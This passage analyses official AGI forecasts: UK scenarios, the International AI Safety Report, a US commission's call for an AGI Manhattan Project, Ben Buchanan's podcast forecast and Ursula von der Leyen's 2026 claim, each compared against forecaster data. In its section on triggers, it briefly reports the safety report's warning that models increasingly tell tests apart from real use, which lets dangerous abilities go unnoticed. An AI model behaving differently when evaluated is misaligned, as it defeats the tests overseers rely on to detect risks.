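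The danger is that scenarios this broad can never be wrong. The office says that the real future will contain elements of each, and a minister can pick whichever one supports a policy already chosen. The office also reports that departments use the scenarios widely, but that doesn't show whether they have improved any policy.

Some decisions don't need probabilities. The first edition identified "low regret" measures that help in every scenario, such as teaching people to use AI safely and working with other countries. Expensive measures that help in only one scenario are different. Suppose that a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only in "Take-Off". It is worth the money if the chance of "Take-Off" is above

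1 ÷ 20 = 5%.

Ministers would need to know whether the chance was nearer 1% or 20% to decide, but they wouldn't need an exact figure. The Cabinet Office already scores the likelihood of the worst-case scenarios in the National Risk Register, including events that have never happened in Britain. The Government Office for Science could do the same for AI, using broad bands, and readers could then compare its advice with the forecasters'.

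## The International AI Safety Report and its refusal to give a date

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU, the UN and the countries present agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The International AI Safety Report has since appeared in an interim edition, two full editions and two short updates. It treats AGI as a possibility and gives governments a range of speeds for AI progress instead of a date for AGI. The range has always been wide, and in 2026 it ran from a standstill to dramatic acceleration.

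### Commissioned by governments, written by scientists

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared in May 2024 after about six months' work by 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributors and appeared in January 2025, shortly before an AI summit in Paris. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100 contributors and appeared in February 2026.

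Thirty governments, the EU and the UN nominated the members of an advisory panel for the interim edition, and the OECD joined them for the first full edition. Some nominees were officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser. Others came from academia or industry, such as Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. The panel for the 2026 edition has nominees from 29 countries, which no longer include the United States.

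The British government started the project, runs part of its secretariat through AISI and holds the copyright. But the panel only comments on drafts, and the writers have full discretion over the content. Each edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of any government that supported it. The report is therefore official only in that governments commissioned it, and none of them has adopted its claims about the pace of AI.

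For the interim edition, Bengio and the secretariat sought consensus among the panel and let members record any remaining disagreement. Only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did so. He thought the tone was too negative and feared that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. Nobody recorded an objection to the range for future progress, perhaps because it was wide enough to include everyone's opinion.

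### Why the writers gave a range

The International AI Safety Report covers "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as ChatGPT can. Bengio's interim report warns against confusing this with AGI, which it defines as a possible future system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Because the report covers general-purpose AI, it did not have to predict when AGI would arrive, but it still had to discuss how fast AI would improve.

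Experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Developers were increasing the computing power used to train their leading models about fourfold each year. Some experts thought that much more computing power, perhaps with moderate new ideas, could produce AI that performed at a broadly human level or beyond on most cognitive tasks. Others thought that current systems lacked essential abilities, such as causal reasoning, and would need conceptual breakthroughs. Such breakthroughs are rare and unpredictable, so they could take many years.

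The writers did give a dated projection for computing power. If trends continued, developers would by the end of 2026 train some models with 40 to 100 times as much computing power as the largest models of 2023, and use it 3 to 20 times as efficiently. The combined gain would be between

40 × 3 = 120 times and 100 × 20 = 2,000 times.

Even a precise figure would not have given a date for human-level AI. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that relate computing power to how accurately a language model predicts the next word, but these laws are little help in predicting which practical abilities come with a given level of accuracy. Some abilities, such as adding large numbers, had appeared only in models above a certain size, and researchers disagreed about whether better measurements would have given earlier warning. The International AI Safety Report concluded that there was no agreed method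 for predicting the pace of progress.

### The results that arrived after the deadline

Bengio's first full report kept the same range and extended the projection for computing power to 10,000 times by 2030. At fourfold growth a year, an increase of that size takes

log₄(10,000) ≈ 6.6 years.

The International AI Safety Report judged this probably feasible, but said that limits on data, chips, money and electricity would more likely than not make the growth unsustainable after the 2020s.

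The International AI Safety Report presented mixed evidence on AI's abilities. On MATH, a set of mathematical problems, some of competition standard, the best score had risen from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% for OpenAI's o1 in 2024. But when researchers added irrelevant sentences to primary school problems, the accuracy of an early version of o1 fell by 17.5%.

Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out, OpenAI announced early test results for o3, a stronger reasoning model. Bengio added a note near the front saying that o3 had done significantly better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one test of abstract reasoning, he wrote, it had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach.

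According to the note, progress might remain fast or even accelerate, and readers should remember that AI had gained abilities since the risk assessments were written. Footnotes beside the passages on future progress referred to the note.

The report's account of what AI could do was thus out of date in less than two months, before the public had seen it. Its explanation of why AI was improving held up better. The writers had described the method behind o1, which writes out long chains of reasoning and so uses more computing power on each question. They had also allowed for extremely rapid progress, so o3 did not contradict them, whereas a single date for AGI might have needed revision. But the range of progress they allowed for was not very sensitive to evidence, since it stayed the same after a result that surprised the chair.

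### More frequent editions

Bengio's team responded by publishing more often. In an October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that AI was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication. A second update that November (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management.

The October update reported that the length of task AI could complete half the time had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Going from 18 minutes to 120 takes

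log₂(120 ÷ 18) ≈ 2.7 doublings,

or one about every 4.4 months. The writers didn't calculate this or extend the trend, though it was much faster than the seven months METR had reported in March 2025. They also reported weak results on realistic work. The best agents completed only 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, and the best model succeeded at 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip.

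The update gave no range for future progress, but it quoted a prediction by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would "almost certainly" (95–100%) make cyberattacks more effective by 2027. Bengio and colleagues were therefore willing to repeat an official forecast with a date and a probability, at least for a narrow development that had already begun.

The figure for task length was soon out of date. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 320 minutes on METR's enlarged set of tasks.

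The 2026 International AI Safety Report draws on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) treats stalling and slowing as separate paths and judges all four paths plausible. In its lowest case, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was when the paper came out.

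The previous edition's range started at "slow" progress. After a year of large gains, the new edition explicitly added the possibility of a plateau. The Government Office for Science did the reverse in June 2026 by assuming in every scenario for 2030 that AI would be substantially better than in 2026. Neither gave a probability for a plateau, so it is impossible to say how far they disagree.

The editions' figures on task length also seem to use different success rates, so a planner who compared them could wrongly conclude that AI had got worse. According to the October edition, AI could complete some coding tasks of over two hours, but that figure is for success half the time. According to the February edition, AI could "reliably" complete some of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This second figure seems to use a stricter standard, probably 80%, since GPT-5's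 published horizon at 80% was 25 minutes.

### Whether so wide a range helps a planner

METR's time horizon illustrates how wide the 2026 range is. The table below extrapolates Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute time horizon from February 2026 to the end of 2029, at METR's long-run doubling time and at the faster rate that AISI estimated in May 2026.

| Path | Software task an AI completes half the time, end of 2029 |
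|---|---|
| Plateau | About 5 hours |
| Current rate, doubling every 196 days | About 830 hours, or five working months |
| Current rate, doubling every 4.2 months | About 12,000 hours, or six working years |
| Acceleration | Longer still |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and METR's tests can't measure anything close to the longer times. But they show that the middle path is ambiguous, because "current rates" could mean five months or six years, depending on the period used to measure the rate. By May 2026, METR had already put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so on this measure AI had not stopped at the level of early 2026, though it could still plateau at a higher one.

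The range gives a planner some guidance. A budget or law that makes sense only if AI stalls, or only if it accelerates, is risky. The International AI Safety Report also names causes that a government can monitor, such as energy supply and the use of AI in AI research. However, its summary doesn't estimate how likely each path is, and a planner with limited money needs at least a rough idea.

Disagreement among experts is a poor reason for leaving out probabilities, because surveys exist to combine differing opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, for example, expected on average that 23% of their panel would call progress rapid in 2030. That figure is more informative than a list of possible paths, though it isn't quite a probability.

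A better reason for not giving a date is that many readers would have mistaken a probability of AGI by 2030 for the joint forecast of some 30 governments, when it would have been the average of a few dozen scientists' guesses. Governments chose the advisory panel, but not for its skill at forecasting.

Bengio's first full report also describes a way to prepare without a date. It says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because their measures may prove useless if they act early and may come too late if they wait for strong evidence. Some companies and governments are therefore developing rules under which new evidence of a risk triggers a particular safeguard.

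Such triggers suit measures that take effect quickly, such as restricting who can use a model. They don't suit those that take years to prepare, such as training inspectors or retraining workers, because waiting for the trigger would mean starting too late. Decisions about these slower measures depend on how likely fast progress is. Triggers also require reliable tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 edition that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

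### Numbers a reader can trace

Most of the numbers in these editions come from other people's research, which the writers cite. The bibliographies put an asterisk beside any work that an AI company published and any preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. The figures for computing power come from Epoch AI. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked there, is also listed as one of the report's writers.

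Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, though the writers still cited company research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers of the first full edition, and OpenAI joined them for the second. The companies may have influenced the text, but readers know which ones commented.

Readers can seldom check a political speech this way. In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen told the EU's annual budget conference that "we expect" AI to approach human reasoning the following year, but she cited no source in that sentence. Bengio's first full report had come out that January, and the EU's nominee to its panel worked at the European AI Office. Anyone preparing the speech could have read in the report that very fast progress was only one of several views among experts.

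OpenAI had not yet released o3 when Bengio wrote his note, so most readers could confirm that OpenAI had announced the results but could not test the model themselves. Bengio cautioned that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world.

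## A congressional commission and a White House adviser in Washington, 2024 to 2025

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI before China did. It gave no date for AGI. Bengio's group of scientists also gave no date, and did not urge anyone to build it. In March 2025, Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI until that January, said on a podcast that AGI would quite likely arrive during Donald Trump's presidency. Most forecasters expected it to take longer.

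### A Manhattan Project without a date

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. All 12 members supported its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and they singled out ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important. The first was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

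The programme would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defense secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan and Apollo projects had also worked through contracts with industry, and that the commission had largely left the details to the executive branch.

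The commission's definition of AGI contains two different standards. It covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched human capabilities would meet the first standard but not the second. AI could meet the first standard years before the second, and the British scenarios of 2026 treat them as separate levels of capability.

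The recommendation includes no estimate of when AGI might arrive, and the rest of the 793-page report doesn't mention AGI. The Manhattan Project built a bomb in about three years and Apollo put people on the Moon in eight, but the comparison with them doesn't imply a similar timeline for AGI, because a government can start a crash programme without knowing how long it will take. The commission assumed that AGI was achievable and worth racing for. That is compatible with AGI arriving in 2027 or in 2045, so the commission can't be placed ahead of or behind forecasters.

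The commissioners could have cited a date for AGI from sources available in Washington. *Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page by the technology and national security think tank SCSP, says AGI "could arrive as soon as 2025-2027" and cites sources from 2024. That wording gives only the early end of a range.

### The evidence for a race

The commission took testimony from 59 witnesses at six hearings in 2024. It based its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), on one of these hearings, expert consultations and open sources. Nine witnesses spoke at that hearing, according to the transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). They included a lawyer, a cybersecurity executive, and researchers from RAND and two other think tanks, but nobody from a company building the most advanced AI models.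 The three panels covered the risks of Chinese technology products, China's military use of AI and quantum technology, and its commercial progress, and none was about AGI.

The chapter puts the United States ahead of China in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, and it cites industry figures who thought Chinese companies were at least one or two years behind. These comparisons help in judging which country would win a race to AGI, but the chapter doesn't estimate how far either is from it. The commission received classified briefings, so it may have had evidence that it couldn't publish.

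Kuiken said he had proposed the idea to his colleagues. He told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than expected. This is a precaution against Chinese progress and doesn't depend on a forecast of AGI. He also said that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed". He had apparently adopted the AI industry's goal without its dates for reaching it.

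Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, went further and told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Critics replied that nothing in the commission's report supported this. China's government had said in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its plan described an industry and uses for the technology, not a machine that could do everything people can. Some readers thought the critics relied too much on an old public document. China's private intentions could have changed since 2017, but that possibility isn't evidence for Helberg's claim.

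The commission's staff later gave a different account of China's strategy. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, repeats the commission's definition of AGI but says that the Chinese term often translated as AGI refers to broadly capable systems without equating them with human intelligence. In her account, China seeks leadership by spreading AI through its factories and services rather than by building a single breakthrough model. Luong was one of the nine witnesses in 2024, before she joined the staff.

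Spending in 2025 also suggests that American companies were doing most of the racing. Luong reports estimates of at least $350 billion in capital spending by four large American technology companies and less than $40 billion by China's main cloud providers, although another estimate for China was $98 billion. But American export controls limited the chips that Chinese companies could buy, so their low spending may not reflect a lack of ambition. Luong leaves open whether China chose its strategy or had to adopt it.

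Critics also found basic technical errors in the commission's chapter. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew the technology well had checked the text, which is a good reason not to treat the recommendation as a technical judgement that AGI was near. The commission could still be right that AGI would matter enormously.

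The most serious objection was that a public call to race could push China into a race it had not begun. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. He was addressing who should have AGI if somebody was about to build it, but the commission did not discuss when that might happen.

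### Buchanan's words and Klein's

Buchanan appeared on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast on 4 March 2025, six weeks after leaving the White House, in an episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Klein opened by saying that AGI was a couple of years away, and that people in AI companies, researchers and former White House officials had been telling him so. Later he said it would arrive within two to three years and asked why the government didn't have a better plan.

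Buchanan was more careful. According to the transcript in Metacast's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, he said he thought "extraordinarily capable AI systems" were coming. He did not love the term AGI but thought it "will fit in the next couple of years, quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". He said nothing about what the government as a whole knew or believed.

He dislikes the term AGI but said it would fit, so this is still a forecast of AGI. During the interview, he defined AGI as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". This is close to the plain definition used here and easier to meet than the commission's, which requires a machine to beat the best people.

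Towards the end, Buchanan called for "intellectual humility". He said one could consistently "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that a transformative technology was coming soon without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. Klein later suggested that Buchanan had been expressing more uncertainty about what to do than about when AGI would arrive. Buchanan's mention of a plan supports that reading, so his call for humility is a poor reason to lower the probability in his opening answer.

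### The forecast against those of the day

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. "Quite likely" isn't on the British intelligence scale of probability terms, but "likely" starts at 55%, so a cautious reading puts Buchanan's estimate at 55% or higher.

Metaculus forecasters gave less. In the copy of 22 February 2025, the harder question had a 25% chance of resolving by 10 October 2026 and a 50% chance by 4 April 2030. Buchanan's deadline comes 833 days into the 1,272 days between those dates. A straight line gives

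25 + (833 ÷ 1,272 × 25) ≈ 41%.

The figure must be between 25% and 50% whatever the shape of the curve, so Buchanan's probability was higher. By the straight-line estimate, the gap was at least 14 percentage points, or more than 30 if by "likely" he meant about 73%, as the public usually does.

The table uses the same method for the other forecasts. There is no March copy of the weak question, so the table uses the undated copy, which may be from late 2024, and the July 2025 copy.

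| Source | Event | Chance by 20 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan | Almost any cognitive task a human can do | At least 55% |
| Metaculus, harder question | Demanding tests, including building a model car | About 41% |
| Metaculus, weak question | Four easier tests | About 57–64% |
| AI Impacts survey of October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | About 15% |

Buchanan's estimate matches the forecasters' only on the weak question, which requires much less than he predicted. The harder question is a better comparison, though its model car requirement may overstate the gap between his estimate and theirs, and its narrow list of tests may understate it.

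The surveyed researchers were much further from Buchanan's view. The event they were asked about also includes physical tasks, which explains some of the difference. But his lowest plausible figure is more than three times theirs, and physical tasks seem unlikely to account for all of that.

The gap is wider if Buchanan's deadline was "the next couple of years", or about March 2027. "I think" implies a chance above 50%, while the same Metaculus curve gives about 28% by then. But he seems to have mentioned the presidency to allow himself more time, so 2029 is the fairer deadline.

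METR's first chart of task lengths appeared 15 days after the podcast. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour and doubling every 207 days, a model would by January 2029 complete half of all software tasks that take a person

2^(1,426 ÷ 207) ≈ 118 hours,

or about three working weeks. That would certainly be an "extraordinarily capable" system, but it falls well short of one that can do almost any cognitive task. At the faster rates that METR thought possible, models would pass a working month before his deadline. The trend was therefore compatible with Buchanan's forecast if progress sped up, but it didn't make AGI by 2029 the likely outcome.

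### Which trend lines

Buchanan told Klein that some people had always regarded talk of AGI as corporate hype, but that he had seen very clear trend lines while working in the White House, when he had no corporate position. He did not say in that answer which trends he meant.

Several public developments could have informed Buchanan's expectations. The computing power used to train AI models was rising quickly, as were their scores on mathematics and science tests. In December 2024, while Buchanan was still in office, OpenAI announced the o3 results that surprised Bengio. The government also had some information that the public lacked, because Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests.

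These sources are less independent of the companies than Buchanan's answer suggests, because the companies trained the models, published many of the scores and supplied the confidential reports. Even an official with no financial interest in AGI may be extrapolating from the industry's data, and must also decide what level of capability counts as AGI.

Biden's national security memorandum on AI, of 24 October 2024, gave part of the same reasoning. It said that the forces behind recent progress, including better algorithms, better chips and growing investment, showed little sign of weakening, and that AI might continue to become more powerful and general-purpose. But it also said that nobody could predict technological change with certainty, and it gave no date for AGI. Buchanan told Klein that the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left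 office. The memorandum supports him on continued progress in AI, but it doesn't show that the administration as a whole expected AGI by 2029, though the episode's title might suggest that it did.

Buchanan may also have got the date from people at AI companies, but the available record doesn't show that he did. He cited trends, not a person or company. Klein's other callers, some of whom worked at such companies, had, like Buchanan, told Klein that AGI was coming during Trump's term. This match is weak evidence, because a presidential term is an obvious unit of time for someone who has just left the White House.

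### Marcus's objection

A day after the podcast, Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero" in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. He accepted Buchanan's definition and aimed most of his criticism at Klein, who he thought had treated AGI as nearly certain.

He mainly argued that AI still lacked four abilities he had listed in a 2001 book. In his view, an AGI should be able to apply an abstract rule to cases unlike any in its training, reason reliably with abstractions, keep track of individuals and their properties without inventing facts, and understand complicated sentences. To show that AI lacked the first ability, he cited a study in which o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, failed to multiply very long numbers despite immense amounts of training data. He thought AI might gain some of these abilities in two or three years, but very probably not all.

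How strong this argument is depends on whether the four problems are separate. As a rough rule, if all we know about a problem is that it has been open for 25 years, the chance that someone solves it in the next four is

4 ÷ (25 + 4) ≈ 14%.

If the four problems are independent, the chance of solving them all in that time is 0.14 to the fourth power, or about 0.04%. If they all stem from one weakness that a single advance could fix, the chance is 14%, which is still far below 55%.

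But the rule ignores recent progress, which Buchanan was relying on. Marcus noted that a newer model had done better at multiplication than an older one, though he doubted that this meant much because OpenAI had probably trained the newer model on extra mathematics. An AI might also become as reliable as a person without a principled solution to any of the problems Marcus raised. Marcus would not accept that level of reliability in arithmetic, because he was using arithmetic to test whether models had learned a general method. It might be enough under Buchanan's definition, since hardly anyone can multiply 20-digit numbers unaided either.

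Marcus also pointed to disappointing new models, above all OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had taken years of work and was expensive to run. This was good evidence that making models larger had become a less effective way to improve them, but weaker evidence about AI progress as a whole. As Luong points out, OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its last model to rely mainly on larger-scale initial training instead of reasoning. Later in 2025, systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marcus had underestimated how much other methods could still improve AI, although success in a mathematics contest doesn't show that a system has all four abilities.

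The two men's deadlines also differ. Marcus's two to three years end between March 2027 and March 2028, at least ten months before Trump leaves office. AGI in late 2028 would therefore fit both men's predictions, although Marcus clearly expected it to take longer.

Marcus also had a practical worry, that policies such as chip export controls and huge investments in data centres rested almost entirely on the assumption that AGI was near and that language models would lead to it. He overstated this for export controls. The commission supported limiting China's access to chips because of what AI could already do for its economy and armed forces, a reason that holds even without AGI. His point applies better to the commission's proposal for a crash programme. He doubted that a lead of a few months would last, because competitors had quickly copied each new advance. If he is right, the United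 States could spend a great deal on getting to AGI first and keep its advantage only briefly.

### The claim in late 2026

Buchanan's deadline is still more than two years away, but Metaculus forecasters have become less confident that he will be right. In October 2026, their forecasts for the harder question implied about a 33% chance by January 2029, down from 41% in February 2025. Both figures come from linear interpolation between the forecasts' lower quartile and median.

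This fall is smaller than the passage of time alone would have caused. In February 2025, forecasters put 25% of their probability before 10 October 2026 and about 16% between then and Buchanan's deadline. If October 2026 arrived without AGI and nothing else changed, the chance for the remaining period would be

16 ÷ 75 ≈ 21%.

The actual figure of 33% is 1.5 times as high. Forecasters have seen enough progress to make up for much of the time that passed without AGI, but they still think it probably won't arrive by January 2029.

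Later measurements have given Buchanan's forecast more support. METR's time horizons grew much faster after he spoke than its first chart had implied, though OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the longer tasks in the company's own research. Many people would already say he was right if he had predicted only "extraordinarily capable AI systems". To meet his definition of AGI by January 2029, the agents would have to become reliable at ordinary work as well as at well-specified software tasks, and at almost every other kind of cognitive work.

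## The European Commission President's forecast of human reasoning by 2026

On 20 May 2025, eleven weeks after Buchanan's podcast, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the EU's annual budget conference that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. Her deadline was much shorter than Buchanan's, but the event she predicted was vaguer, and whether it has happened depends mostly on what "approach" means. Forecasters thought comparable milestones would probably take longer. The Commission later named the heads of three American technology companies among its sources, and more than 200 scholars asked von der Leyen to retract the claim.

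### An example in a speech about money

Von der Leyen (2025) argued for a more flexible EU budget in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*. The EU sets its main budget for seven years at a time, and officials designed the current one, for 2021 to 2027, in 2019 and 2020. She said that they had allocated 90% of the money from the start and left less than 4% for flexible use, which she considered too little when nobody knew what would come next.

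AI was her first example. She said that during the negotiations over the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that five years later, "we expect this to happen already next year". She added that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, and then turned to floods and heatwaves.

The argument depends on how far the date had moved. If expectations shifted by 24 years in about five, it is risky to fix most spending until 2034 based on today's expectations. She could have made an equally good case for flexibility without confidently predicting 2026, by saying that many forecasters had brought their dates forward by decades. That case would hold even if the 2026 prediction failed, since the failure would be another example of a wrong forecast.

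The Commission proposes and manages the EU budget, so a more flexible budget would probably give it more discretion. It therefore had a small interest in stressing how fast the world was changing.

### From "some expect" to "we expect"

Three months earlier, at the Paris AI summit, von der Leyen had attributed the same expectation to others. She said that three generations of increasingly powerful models had come out in just over a year, and that "some" expected models to approach human reasoning within another year.

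In April 2025, between the two speeches, the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, a programme for building computing capacity and spreading the use of AI. In a line quoted in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), the Commission said the next generation of frontier models was "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", but no longer said who expected this.

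| Date | What would happen | Who expected it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Models approach human reasoning | "Some" | February 2026 |
| April 2025 | Models make a leap "towards" AGI | Nobody named | The next generation of models |
| 20 May 2025 | AI approaches human reasoning | "We" | End of 2026 |

Von der Leyen forecast almost the same event in both speeches, and the deadline she gave in May was about ten months later. The main change was that in May she presented the expectation as shared by the Commission. The April line is harder to compare, because a model can move towards AGI and still be far from it.

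There is no sign that the Commission made its own assessment of AI between February and May. METR published its first chart of task lengths in March, but the chart's main trend was a weak basis for a claim about human reasoning in general. A speechwriter adapting the Paris line could have changed "some" to "we" only so that "we expect" would match "we thought".

"We" might also mean informed people in general. This is the natural reading of the first half of the statement, because the 2050 date resembles outside forecasts from around 2020. But the Commission supplied sources for the statement when asked for evidence, and listeners will reasonably take its president's "we expect" as the Commission's view.

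The rest of the Paris speech suggests the expectation had little influence on policy. Von der Leyen said the AI race had only just begun and Europe should concentrate on using AI in its industries. She announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment, some of it for very large computing centres to train models. Using AI in factories makes sense whether or not machines are about to match human reasoning. The computing centres depend more on continued progress in the largest models, but that progress doesn't have to come within a year.

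### Both dates against the forecasts

"Around 2050" fairly described opinion when officials were designing the budget. The median forecast on Metaculus's question about weakly general AI was about 2050 in early 2020, though only about 20 people had answered. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had estimated 2061 as the year machines would outperform people at every task.

Those forecasts, however, were about machines passing set tests or outperforming people, while the President spoke of AI *approaching* human reasoning. If the 2050 date came from forecasts of AI reaching human level, her sentence compared it with a date for an easier event, which makes the shift look larger than it was.

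The second half was ahead of the forecasts. Her words implied a better than even chance by the end of 2026. The nearest dated copy of Metaculus's weak question, from 18 July 2025, gave a 25% chance by 28 December 2025 and a 50% chance by 2 May 2027. The end of 2026 comes 368 days into the 490 days between those dates, so a straight line gives

25 + (368 ÷ 490 × 25) ≈ 44%.

The copy from the end of August gives the same figure. Forecasters therefore put the chance at least six percentage points lower than she did, on an easy set of tests. For the harder question, the February 2025 copy gives about 27% by the end of 2026, and the August copy gives less than 25%. The researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

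Nobody had asked these groups when AI would "approach human reasoning", and they might have given it a better than even chance of happening by 2026. The comparison is safest with the weak question, where her date was only four months earlier than the median. Forecasts on that question had become about 23 years earlier since early 2020, so she was roughly right about the size of the shift, which she put at 24 years, but too confident about the new date.

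### What the Commission disclosed

Kris Shrishak, a technologist at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), asked the Commission for the documents behind the sentence, which the public has a right to request under EU law. He wrote in EUobserver's *Von der Leyen caught in AI hype trap* that he waited more than four months and got an answer only after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, intervened.

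According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission said it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. It named Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. However, Shrishak said the answer referred to essays and books by technology executives instead of being full of scientific references.

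Bengio's name matters because most accounts of the affair leave him out. He doesn't run an AI company, and his report allowed for both slow and very fast progress, so it could justify concern about AI reaching human reasoning by 2026, but not an expectation that it would.

The three executives were giving different dates in public. These are some of their best-known statements from before the speech, and not necessarily the passages that the Commission supplied:

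- Amodei wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI", which he described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. On the day of von der Leyen's Paris speech, he said it was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030.
- Huang said at Stanford in March 2024 that AI would do well on any test people could set it within five years, or by about March 2029.
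- Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

Of these, only Amodei's statements mention 2026, and he gave it as an early possibility, which is a poor basis for "we expect". If the Commission relied on statements like these, it repeated the earliest date without the uncertainty attached to it.

In the Commission's defence, all three men were describing something harder to achieve than AI that approaches human reasoning. If AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners might exist by 2027, AI somewhat below the human level could well exist in 2026. That inference is reasonable, but it was up to the Commission to make and explain it, and it relies heavily on Amodei being right.

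RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the ICCL complained to the Ombudsman that ChatGPT had generated at least one of the links in the disclosure. The Commission answered that its staff used AI responsibly and with human oversight. An official may just have used ChatGPT to search for a source. But if that happened while staff were answering the request, months after the speech, part of the list may be a later justification rather than a record of what the speechwriters had read. The disclosure is still good evidence that the Commission relied on outside opinion, but weaker evidence of whose opinion the sentence in May was based on.

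### The open letter

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking the President to retract her statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories from Europe, Britain and North America. A week later the letter had more than 200, according to Shrishak and Birhane. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* notes that the signatories worked in fields from computer science to psychology and sociology. They also asked the Commission to get independent scientific advice.

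peberanek (2025), in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, reproduces the central passage. The signatories called the President's statement "unscientific and inaccurate". They described the three executives' claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and said the claims lacked empirical evidence and formal proof. They did not mention Bengio in that passage.

A financial motive doesn't make a claim false. It does make the claim less informative, because someone with a product to sell may say the same thing whether or not it is true. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the Commission initially gives near-human AI in 2026 a 40% chance. Suppose also that executives would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it weren't. After hearing their prediction, the Commission should raise its estimate to

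(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 43%.

If an independent expert would also predict it 90% of the time when it was coming, but only 30% of the time when it wasn't, the same statement from that expert should raise the estimate from 40% to 67%. The executives' statement therefore provides almost no support for the forecast. But it also gives no reason to lower the estimate below 40%, and the signatories would need such a reason to show that the forecast was wrong.

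Executives may also know things outsiders don't, since they see their companies' models before release. That is a reason to listen to them, even if the public can't check what they have seen.

No forecast could meet a demand for formal proof, including a forecast that AI will stay far below human reasoning. By May 2025 there was also some empirical evidence of rapid progress, such as METR's measurements and OpenAI's o3 results, although it didn't make human-level AI in 2026 likely. The Metaculus and survey forecasts are a better argument against the President's forecast than the executives' motives are.

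Shrishak made a different objection in EUobserver, that talk of AI approaching human reasoning has no scientific basis and shows a poor understanding of human beings. He may be right that the phrase is too vague to test, but then it can't be shown to be inaccurate either, which undercuts half of the letter's complaint.

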